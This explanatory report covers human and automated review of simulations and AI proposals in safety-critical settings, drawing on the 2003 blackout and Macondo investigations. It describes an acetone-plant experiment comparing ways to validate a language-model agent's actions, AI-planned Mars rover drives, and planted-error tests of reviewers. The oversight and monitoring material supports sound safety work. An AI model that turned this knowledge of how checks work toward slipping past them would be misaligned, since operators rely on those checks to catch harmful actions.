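The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes what happened to the simulation tools at MISO, which oversaw grid reliability in much of the American Midwest.

MISO used two programs in sequence. The first, a state estimator, normally ran every five minutes and calculated the voltages and flows across the grid from measurements and a model of which lines were in service. The second, a contingency analysis, started from that result and simulated possible events, such as the loss of another line.

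| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The state estimator's result conflicts with the measurements, because the model shows a line in service that is actually out |
| 13:00 to 13:07 | An analyst corrects the line's status and runs both programs successfully by hand, but forgets to turn the automatic run back on and goes to lunch |
| 14:02 | Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, touches a tree and shuts down |
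| About 14:40 | Staff discover that the automatic run is off and restart it, but the estimator fails again |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects the Stuart–Atlanta line, but an operator says it is in service |
| 15:29 | The operator phones PJM, the neighbouring grid's coordinator, and they establish that the line is out |
| 15:41 | The contingency analysis succeeds when staff run it by hand |
| 16:04 | Both programs are working automatically again, about two minutes before the blackout begins to spread |

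Unlike in the other three cases, nobody here approved a misleading scenario. Both times, the software detected the mismatch and people traced it to the right line. Review failed because, for nearly four hours, they mostly had no current scenario to review. The automatic run would have happened about 18 times between 13:07 and 14:40. A screen showing the age of the latest result might have revealed the problem much sooner.

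The mistaken answer at 15:09 caused another 20 minutes of delay. The engineer had correctly identified the line but kept trying to make the model work with it in service, because a colleague had said it was. The phone call that settled the question could have been made at the start.

It is uncertain how much a working analysis would have helped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force later simulated the grid of FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble began, and found that after FirstEnergy lost a line at 15:05, some further failures would have pushed other lines beyond their emergency limits. An up-to-date analysis could therefore have given about an hour's warning, but FirstEnergy did not run its own. Its alarms had also stopped working shortly after 14:14, and its operators did not know. They discounted other people's reports of growing problems because of the outdated information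 on their screens.

MISO also regarded its tools as still under development at the time, so the stale model was one of several causes. The Stuart–Atlanta line outage mattered only because it disabled the estimator, and it had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's power flows.

### The Macondo well, 2010

In April 2010, BP was preparing to cement the last steel pipe into its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The cement fills the gap between pipe and rock and should keep oil and gas from entering the well. If the pipe sits off-centre, the cement can leave channels of drilling mud through which gas may flow. Devices called centralisers hold the pipe in the middle. BP's contractor Halliburton simulated the cementing several times, and the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the presidential commission on the spill describes how BP used the results.

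| Date of simulation | Centralisers assumed | Prediction | BP's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | None specified; the pipe was simply assumed to be well centred | No significant channels | Relied on the result in choosing the pipe design |
| 15 April | 6 | Channels | Decided to get more centralisers |
| 15 April | 10, then 21 | Fewer channels, with the fewest at 21 | Ordered 15 more, to arrive by helicopter |
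| 18 April | 7 | Channels and "SEVERE" gas-flow potential | Went ahead with 6 |

BP took the warning seriously at first. Gregg Walz, a BP manager, ordered the extra centralisers because "we needed to be consistent with honoring the model." The centralisers that reached the rig on 16 April had separate collars, which BP's engineers had not expected. John Guide, another BP manager, feared that they could slip or get stuck on the way down, and noted that installing them would take 10 hours. He cancelled the plan, and Walz agreed. Neither consulted the centraliser technician whom BP had flown out with the parts.

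Guide's concern was reasonable, since a stuck pipe would have been a serious problem. But BP's engineers weighed that risk only against a cement repair, which they thought was the worst result of using six centralisers. They did not consider that using six might make a blowout more likely.

BP did not tell Halliburton about the decision. Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer who ran the simulations, heard about it indirectly and asked BP to confirm it. He got no reply and ran the model again. At 9 p.m. on 18 April, he emailed the result as an attachment to the latest cementing procedure. By then, BP had been lowering the pipe into the well for more than 17 hours.

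The warning was also easy to miss. In Halliburton's *Production Casing Design Report* (2010), the section on gas flow comes after those on volumes, pump rates and horsepower, on page 18 or later. A diagram showed the predicted channels as jagged lines, without explanation. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, BP's engineers only skimmed these predictions, if they read them at all. Gagliano did discuss channels with Walz the next morning, and Walz raised them with Guide, but BP went ahead. Gagliano himself later said he "did not think there would be a well control issue". A Halliburton official quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Halliburton officials defend Macondo well's cement job* similarly said the signs of channelling had not caused alarm.

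The simulation assumed seven evenly spaced centralisers, although BP had used six and spaced them unevenly, and it used the wrong reservoir pressure. The pressure error is the most directly relevant to the gas warning, because it could change how much gas the model predicts will enter the cement. The centraliser errors may have mattered less. Two-thirds of the real centralisers were within 15 feet of their simulated positions, and having one fewer would have made the centring worse.

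The investigators called this the most accurate simulation of the job before the blowout, but they would not rely on it as evidence of what had happened. Halliburton argued that corrected inputs would still have produced channels. It never supplied a corrected run, and the investigators inferred that the results did not help its case. Nobody knows whether the simulation was right, partly because BP did not ask for a run with the correct inputs while there was still time.

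BP could also have tested the finished cement. A team from the oilfield services company Schlumberger was waiting on the rig to run the test, which would have cost about $128,000. BP sent the team home because no fluid had been lost during the job. The lack of losses was evidence that cement had not leaked into the rock, but it gave little or no information about channels. Skipping the test probably saved eight hours. Most companies would not have run it at that stage, but the investigators thought BP should have because this job was unusually risky.

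In another incident at the well, the crew dismissed a pressure reading that disagreed with a model. On 19 April, pumping mud through the well at the lowest rate took 137 pounds per square inch of pressure, but the model had predicted 370. BP asked for a new calculation, which again gave a much higher figure than the gauge. The crew concluded that the gauge was probably broken, though the investigators found no evidence that anyone checked or replaced it. BP has since argued that the gauge was right and the model was wrong.

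The well blew out on 20 April. The investigators were certain that the cement had failed but could not determine why. They thought the cement mixture was very likely unstable and that oil and gas probably entered through the bottom of the pipe. Poor centring of the pipe could still have damaged the cement outside it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling blamed a series of missteps and "an overall failure of management", so better review of the simulation alone might not have prevented the disaster.

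### How the failures differ

| Accident | Main failure in the review | Check that was available |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Engineers used the model outside its validated range and discounted its warning | Photograph the wing |
| 737 MAX | The simulated scenario left out alerts with the same cause | Start the test with a false sensor reading |
| Blackout | The starting state was stale, and then the automatic run was off | Look at the time of the last run and phone the neighbouring grid |
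| Macondo | Managers set aside a warning without correcting its inputs | Run the model again and test the cement |

In two of these accidents, people overruled the software. Crater had predicted severe damage, and Halliburton's model had predicted severe gas flow. Neither accident fits the usual picture of automation bias, and telling the reviewers to be more sceptical of models would not have helped. BP's engineers may have ignored the last simulation because they were already sceptical of Halliburton's modelling.

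Reviewers were much less sceptical when they liked the result. BP relied almost entirely on the simulation of 14 April, although its engineers knew that the data were incomplete. The Columbia team doubted Crater's prediction of deep damage but trusted the model's reputation for overestimating damage. Reviewers can guard against this by asking whether they would raise the same objection to the opposite result. For example, if the foam was too large for Crater to show that the wing was in danger, Crater could not show that the wing was safe either.

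In both cases, the people who made the decisions also knew less about the simulation's weaknesses than the people who ran it. The Columbia analysts explained the size problem at seven in the morning, but it was missing from the summary by eight. An operator who sees only "no jam predicted" is in the same position as the managers at the later meeting.

### Why accidents cannot give a catch rate

Accident reports are a very selective sample, so these four cases don't show that people are generally bad at reviewing simulations. Investigators study a review because something went wrong afterwards. If a reviewer catches the error, there is usually no accident to investigate, and the company has little reason to publicize the error.

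The number of accidents depends on three things:

accidents = N × (1 − c) × h

Accident reports alone are not enough to work out what share of wrong scenarios reviewers catch. Suppose an industry has had five accidents caused by errors that reviewers missed, and one in ten missed errors causes an accident. Reviewers must then have missed about 50 errors. If they reviewed 1,000 wrong scenarios, they caught about 95 percent of them, but if they reviewed 100, they caught only about half.

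The Columbia investigation contains several smaller examples of this selection. NASA's problem database included a foam strike only if managers had formally declared it an anomaly, which hid the full extent of the trend. The investigators knew of seven flights on which foam had come off the same part of the tank, and NASA had overlooked two of them until the board asked for a review of old pictures. Seven is about 6 percent of the 113 flights, but only 72 flights had good enough pictures to tell, so the better estimate is about 10 percent.

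Five of the seven losses were on Columbia flights. The board thought this was probably because Columbia had better camera coverage, with pictures from 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of 30 for the shuttle Discovery. Camera coverage may not fully explain the difference, since Columbia also had more losses per photographed mission (5 of 26, against 2 of 47 for the other shuttles), but seven losses are too few to be sure.

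While Columbia was in orbit, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group that included Rocha, but showed the worst results only to his managers and a few selected engineers.

A run of successes can mislead managers. NASA justified continuing to fly partly by noting that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. But if the risk of such damage were 2.6 percent per flight, there would still be a 5 percent chance of 112 safe flights in a row. A plant that has approved 112 simulated scenarios without an accident has no better evidence that its reviews work, and its evidence is probably weaker, since many wrong approvals do no visible harm.

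Investigators know in hindsight which of many warnings mattered, an advantage the people at the time lacked. Nearly all shuttles landed safely, with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. Judging how unreasonable it was to discount Crater's warning would require knowing how often engineers had discounted similar warnings and been right.

### Catches on the record

The same investigations document some reviews that succeeded, though most did so only in part. At Macondo, Gagliano replaced the assumption that the pipe was properly centred with measurements of the well, and found the channels that the 14 April simulation had missed. BP's engineers understood the result and had more centralisers on the way within hours. The review had worked until Guide reversed the decision to use them the next day.

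MISO's staff twice found the line that was wrong in their model's starting state. The first time, they took about 45 minutes to get from the bad result to a good one. The second time, they took about an hour to get from the restart to a working contingency analysis, including 20 minutes lost to the mistaken answer. Both times, the software had already signalled that something was wrong, so these cases provide little evidence of how well people notice an error without such a signal.

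Some published cases of reviewers catching errors did not come from accident investigations. For example, machine operators corrected Law's model of a pet-food factory. These cases have the opposite bias to accident investigations, because consultants are more likely to write about projects that went well. Neither kind of source records every review, so combining them would not produce a catch rate either.

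A different crew had recovered the same Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash. They faced the same false sensor reading, shaking control column and automatic nose-down movements. The captain switched off the stabiliser motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return almost immediately and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to their destination and landed safely.

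The captain changed one thing, watched the response and changed it back, as a good reviewer would, although he was not reviewing a simulated scenario. The NTSB would probably have had no reason to describe this flight if the next one had also landed safely. In the NTSB's account, the captain reported three alerts to an engineer after landing, but there is no mention of him reporting the automatic nose-down movements or the switches that had stopped them.

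## Combining automatic checks with human review, and measuring the result

Software could have made some of the checks that people missed in these accidents. A short program could have compared the volume of Columbia's foam with Crater's test data, or sounded an alarm when MISO's latest grid analysis was more than ten minutes old. Such checks run however busy the control room is, but they cover only what somebody thought to program. A plant has to decide which checks to give to software and which to people, and then test whether the two together catch errors.

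### Five ways to check an AI agent's actions

Vyas and Mercangöz built the simulated acetone plant described earlier to compare ways of checking an AI agent's proposals after a fault. No human reviewers took part, but each proposal raised much the same problem as the approve button on the bottling line, because the check had to determine whether the plant would do better with the change than without it.

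The agent was a language model that received alarms, measurements and a ranked list of likely faults. It could propose up to three commands at a time, such as starting a standby pump, reducing the feed or changing a temperature target, but it could not override the plant's protective system. Software first confirmed that the plant could accept the commands. One of five arrangements then determined whether they went ahead:

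| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| No validation | The first workable proposal goes ahead |
| Language-model judge | A second call to the same language model reviews the proposal against written criteria |
| Digital twin | A copy of the plant simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the proposal |
| Fixed rules | Software checks a form that the agent fills in for each command, covering the evidence, the hazard, the agent's authority and the required procedure |
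| Fixed rules and simulation | The same rules, plus a 30-minute simulation that rejects any proposal that crosses a protective limit or greatly reduces the safety margin |

When a check rejected a proposal, the agent received the reasons and could try again, up to a total of four proposals. Each of the 20 scenarios had one to three faults, and 18 ended in a plant stop without an agent.

The researchers tested four small language models and ran each combination of model, arrangement and scenario once. They also tested one model, GPT-5 nano, under two sets of procedures. In the first, it could act again every five minutes while software still detected a fault. In the second, which all four models used, the agent made one decision per fault and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. The table gives the number of plant stops out of 20:

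| Language model | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Validation helped when GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions. In one scenario, a hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity, and the agent without validation kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure target. The plant kept running through the fault but stopped about 50 minutes after the fault ended, because these changes had drained a drum elsewhere in the process. With validation by the digital twin, the agent kept the plant running.

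The results under the second set of procedures are less consistent. With validation, the three more capable models had between 5 and 8 stops, far fewer than the 18 without an agent, but they had only 7 without validation. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agents, not the checks. Fixed rules gave GPT-5 nano its best result and Qwen3 its worst. With one run per scenario, differences of one or two stops could easily be due to chance. The two sets of procedures also differed in their methods for diagnosing faults and explaining rejections, so comparing them can't show that acting less often is better.

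In seven scenarios, the plant stopped under most arrangements, so the checks could do little to help the more capable models. Four of these scenarios involved a loss of condenser cooling, and three involved a leaking drum.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained most from fixed rules, which cut its stops from 13 to 7. A second opinion from the same model raised them to 15. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unvalidated agent did nothing, while the agent with rules started the standby pump within two and a half minutes, so blocking bad actions can't fully explain the improvement. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form and the feedback may have guided the model towards a usable command, but they did not test this separately.

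The reported dollar savings add little information beyond the number of stops, because about 90 percent of the dollar gap between the plant without agents and the same plant without faults comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

### A twin that was an exact copy

The digital twin in this test used the same equations as the simulated plant and started from its true condition, including any faults the agent had failed to identify. No real twin has that advantage. In the earlier fouled condenser example, the model used 90 percent effectiveness when the true figure was 70. This test could not produce such an error, so it shows how well a simulation check can work when the simulation is accurate.

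Even with a digital twin that copied the plant exactly, the Llama agent still stopped the plant 12 times, because a simulation can reject a bad proposal but can't supply a better one. The twin was also very strict, accepting the first proposal as a full recovery in only 3 percent of GPT-5 nano's repeated decisions. Unlike an operator who can only approve or reject, the software could carry out the best partial remedy when no proposal achieved a full recovery, provided that remedy was better than doing nothing.

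The researchers paused the simulated plant while the agent and the checks ran. GPT-5 nano averaged 8 seconds per decision without validation, 28 with fixed rules and 118 with the digital twin. Mistral, running on the researchers' own hardware, took 405 seconds with the twin, or almost seven minutes. If the plant's reflux pump fails and nobody acts, the plant stops in about seven minutes, so without the pause Mistral's decision would probably have come too late.

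In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz looked for the best single action in each scenario. In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no action they tried kept the simulated plant within its limits. They did not test combinations of actions, which might have worked. When every available action is bad, the right response is to escalate, for example by calling an engineer or shutting down in a controlled way. Correctly rejecting each proposal does not deal with the fault, so a review screen should offer escalation beside the approve and reject buttons.

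### Which checks to automate

Fixed rules suit questions with a definite answer. Software can compare a scenario's starting values with live readings, check balances and equipment limits, look for missing timestamps, and compare the scenario with the list of tested conditions. It can run these checks on every scenario before a person sees any of them, which leaves the reviewer more time for harder questions.

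Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, cites a trial run of planned actions on a digital twin as a case where ordinary software can judge a solution that AI has found. Limits on outputs, such as an interlock that restricts a valve's position, are also useful. But Adelard points out that staying within safe limits doesn't show that an AI system is worth using, because even a random number generator could stay within them.

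Software can also try to detect when an AI system receives data unlike its training data, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods. Many AI systems display a confidence value, but Adelard considers it an approximation at best and warns against reading it as a probability. A forecast labelled "95 percent confident" could be wrong much more than 5 percent of the time.

Software can also calculate how long a reviewer has to decide. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the "last time to decide" in power grids, the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a plant showed this time beside each request, operators could review the most urgent requests first and use a safe default when too little time remained for a proper review.

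People are most useful for questions that depend on something outside the software:

| Question for the reviewer | Bottling-line example | Why an automatic check may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan serve its purpose? | The slower shift avoids a jam but delays an urgent order | Nobody entered the order as a target |
| Does local knowledge contradict it? | Caps from this supplier stick in humid weather | No sensor measures stickiness |
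| Is an event missing? | The line has to stop for cleaning at ten o'clock | The cleaning schedule is on a whiteboard |
| Does the model apply? | A mechanic fitted a different spring this morning | Speed and temperature are still within the tested ranges |

Railway companies are considering a similar division of work. Mussi and colleagues describe systems in which an AI assistant suggests how to reschedule trains after a disruption, and controllers check its suggestions against operational priorities or information that the AI lacks. They drew up these examples with railway, power and air traffic organisations, but give no measurements of how well controllers perform these checks.

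Automatic checks could also make reviewers less careful. An operator who sees eight green ticks may assume that somebody has checked everything, and then miss the cleaning stop because there was no warning about it. The screen should list what the software did not check, and ideally include questions about those points for the operator to answer.

### An AI-planned drive on Mars

Planners for NASA's Perseverance rover combine simulation checks with human review. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so they can't steer the rover as it moves. Like the bottling operator, they have to approve a plan before they can see how it turns out.

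On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a path with waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, engineers at the NASA laboratory ran them through the rover's digital twin and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands worked with the rover's software.

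Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the engineers' review of Claude's routes. The engineers also had pictures taken from the ground that Claude had not seen, which showed more clearly where sand ripples lined a narrow passage. The rover's drivers changed that part of the route and otherwise made only minor changes. Sand is a serious hazard on Mars, where the earlier rover Spirit got permanently stuck in it in 2009.

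The engineers improved the plan because they had both new evidence and experience driving the rover. A plant could likewise give its reviewers a source the software did not use, such as a camera on the capping machine or a call to the mechanic.

The two drives are weak evidence of how reliable the process is. Neither account describes a test in which the engineers were given a dangerous route, so we don't know how often they would catch one. The simulation check covered 500,000 variables, but it may not have included everything that could go wrong. The description of the human review also comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect AI planning to halve route-planning time. This is an estimate, and a plant would need to know how much of the saving came from less checking.

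### How well the proposed remedies work

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recommends ways to keep human review effective when AI helps assess nuclear safety. These reviews can take months, so some of the advice needs adapting for an operator who has minutes. Most of the advice is based on evidence from related tasks, not on trials of the recommended measures.

One recommendation is that reviewers form a view before they see the AI's answer. The studies of timing in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey give this some direct support. The operator can't work out the whole slower shift unaided, but could write down whether output should rise or fall and by roughly how much. Stein would require this first judgement only for conclusions with important safety consequences, because it adds work.

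Showing reviewers several possible diagnoses might stop them from settling on the first one. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a control-room display that shows several. For each possible fault, it gives the AI's confidence and reasons, and shows whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure. It also shows whether a sensor may be faulty and how long remains before the reactor trips.

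Results from the acetone plant give some reason to expect that showing operators a list of possible diagnoses would help. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a simple diagnosis program with two language models. The three systems ranked a true fault first in 14, 15 and 18 of the 20 scenarios, so an operator who saw only the first diagnosis would sometimes have been misled. All three included at least one true fault in their top three in every scenario.

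The operator would still have to choose well from the list, and Cho and Lee have not published a trial with operators. Their design also shows the leading diagnosis in a yellow panel and reveals the alternatives only when the operator selects it, so someone in a hurry might never see them. If the aim is to make people compare diagnoses, it would be better to show two or three side by side from the start.

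A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checks each catch 80 percent of wrong scenarios and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If they share a faulty simulation, they may both miss the same 20 percent. The judge in the acetone experiment was the same language model as the agent, so its poor results with Llama are weak evidence about how an independent check would perform. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira provide a better example, in which AI agents built models from a written description and those models exposed a crane error in a published model. However, independent checks can also reject more sound scenarios. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent and either can block a scenario, together they reject almost 10 percent.

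Adding a second reviewer may not help. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that a colleague has checked. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, but having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. A plant that adds a second reviewer should therefore give that person a separate check and a separate decision to sign.

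Stein also recommends regularly doing some work without AI, so that people keep the skills they need to judge it. This is plausible, because skills fade without practice, but Stein cites no trial of regular unaided work in nuclear review. If the plant recorded the results, it could also compare aided and unaided reviews of similar scenarios to see whether the AI was helping, as the AutoCAMS experiments did by including a group without an aid.

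The evidence for adding explanations is weaker. Stein describes a study of clinicians in which accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The last remedy is to mix scenarios that engineers know are wrong in with the real ones. The AutoCAMS results suggest that people become more careful after discovering an error, so the planted scenarios may improve review as well as measure it.

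### What a catch rate means in practice

A review with a respectable catch rate can still produce mostly mistaken rejections. Suppose that operators review 1,000 scenarios, of which 1 percent are wrong. They catch 80 percent of the wrong ones and also reject 5 percent of the sound ones:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenarios | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Sound scenarios | About 940 | About 50 | 990 |
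| Total | About 942 | About 58 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 58 rejections, or 14 percent, are right. In general, if p is the share of scenarios that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, then

share of rejections that are right = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

The operators reduced the number of wrong scenarios that went ahead from 10 to 2, but 86 percent of their rejections were mistaken, which might lead a manager to conclude that they were obstructing the software. There are about six false rejections for every error caught, so a wrong approval has to cost more than six times as much as a false rejection before the review pays for itself, not counting the reviewers' time. A jam that damages the capping machine probably costs that much, but a slightly slower shift may not.

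The plant can lose fewer sound scenarios by treating a rejection as a request for a closer look, but only when the decision can wait. Spending 10 minutes on each of the 58 rejected scenarios would take an engineer less than 10 hours and could recover many of the sound ones.

Adding automatic checks can make the operators' figures look worse even when the whole process improves. Suppose software first removes 5 of the 10 wrong scenarios, without rejecting any sound ones, and operators still catch 80 percent of the other 5. One wrong scenario now gets through instead of two. But the operators make 4 correct rejections and about 50 false ones, so only 7 percent of their rejections are right. Their catch rate might also fall, because the errors that software misses are likely to be harder for people to catch too.

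Vyas and Mercangöz argue that the number of accepted or rejected actions is a poor measure of a checking system, and that avoided stops, missed chances to recover and the cost of each decision matter more. A plant could measure these in a training simulator by comparing software checks alone, people alone and both together. The acetone plant's software is public, and Vyas and Mercangöz say it could also be used to compare human operators with AI agents if both had the same information and time, though they report no such comparison.

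### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Neither accident reports nor a plant's ordinary records can provide a catch rate, and asking reviewers what they would do is not enough either. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but followed the alert when it appeared in a cockpit simulator.

Stein recommends blind tests with deliberately inserted errors. The plant can then count how many of the faulty scenarios reviewers reject. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 inserted errors, the measured catch rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 60 and 90 percent.

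A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. If reviewers really miss a share m of such errors, their chance of catching all n planted ones is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

After 30 tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a miss, or nearly six years at one test a week. When there are very few tests, the exact formula is more accurate than the 3/n approximation. Two successes in two attempts, as with the Perseverance drives, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent.

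This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If five operators each review the same six planted errors, the plant has 30 results on only six errors. Thirty versions of the same outdated cap setting would be even less informative. The planted errors should therefore be of different kinds, including misread requests, wrong parameters, missing events and use outside the validated range. The plant should report results for each kind separately, because a good average can hide a kind of error that nobody notices.

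The test also has to resemble ordinary work. If only 1 percent of real scenarios are wrong but every tenth scenario contains a planted error, reviewers will learn to expect errors and may catch more than usual. Planting fewer errors avoids this but makes the measurement take longer. One compromise is to plant a few errors in normal work, run larger tests in a training simulator, and compare the two catch rates.

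Reviewers should receive sound test scenarios as well as flawed ones, or someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Recorded events make good sound scenarios because they are known to be possible. A reviewer who rejects an accurate replay of a real jam as implausible has made a false rejection.

The software must block any command based on a planted scenario from reaching the machinery, even if the operator approves it, and the plant should not run the test during a real upset. Afterwards, the plant should tell the operator which scenario was wrong and which reading would have revealed it. If the plant punishes misses, operators will probably reject more scenarios, which raises both the measured catch rate and the number of false rejections.

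Stein suggests monitoring other figures between tests, such as how often reviewers accept or modify the AI's recommendations. A fall in modifications might mean people have stopped checking, but it could also mean the AI has improved. If reviewers also miss more planted errors of the same difficulty, the first explanation becomes much more likely.

### Official requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which will not include every industrial scenario tool. It requires designs that let people oversee a system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a July 2026 amendment postponed this obligation to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.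 SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) treats machinery as a special case, so manufacturers need to check which rules cover AI in their machines. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, is guidance for critical infrastructure and has no application date. It calls for oversight mechanisms and plans for AI incidents, and warns that overreliance can cause operators to miss safety information and lose the skill to run equipment manually. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, its closing section emphasises human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate, so a plant that wants one has to choose its own.
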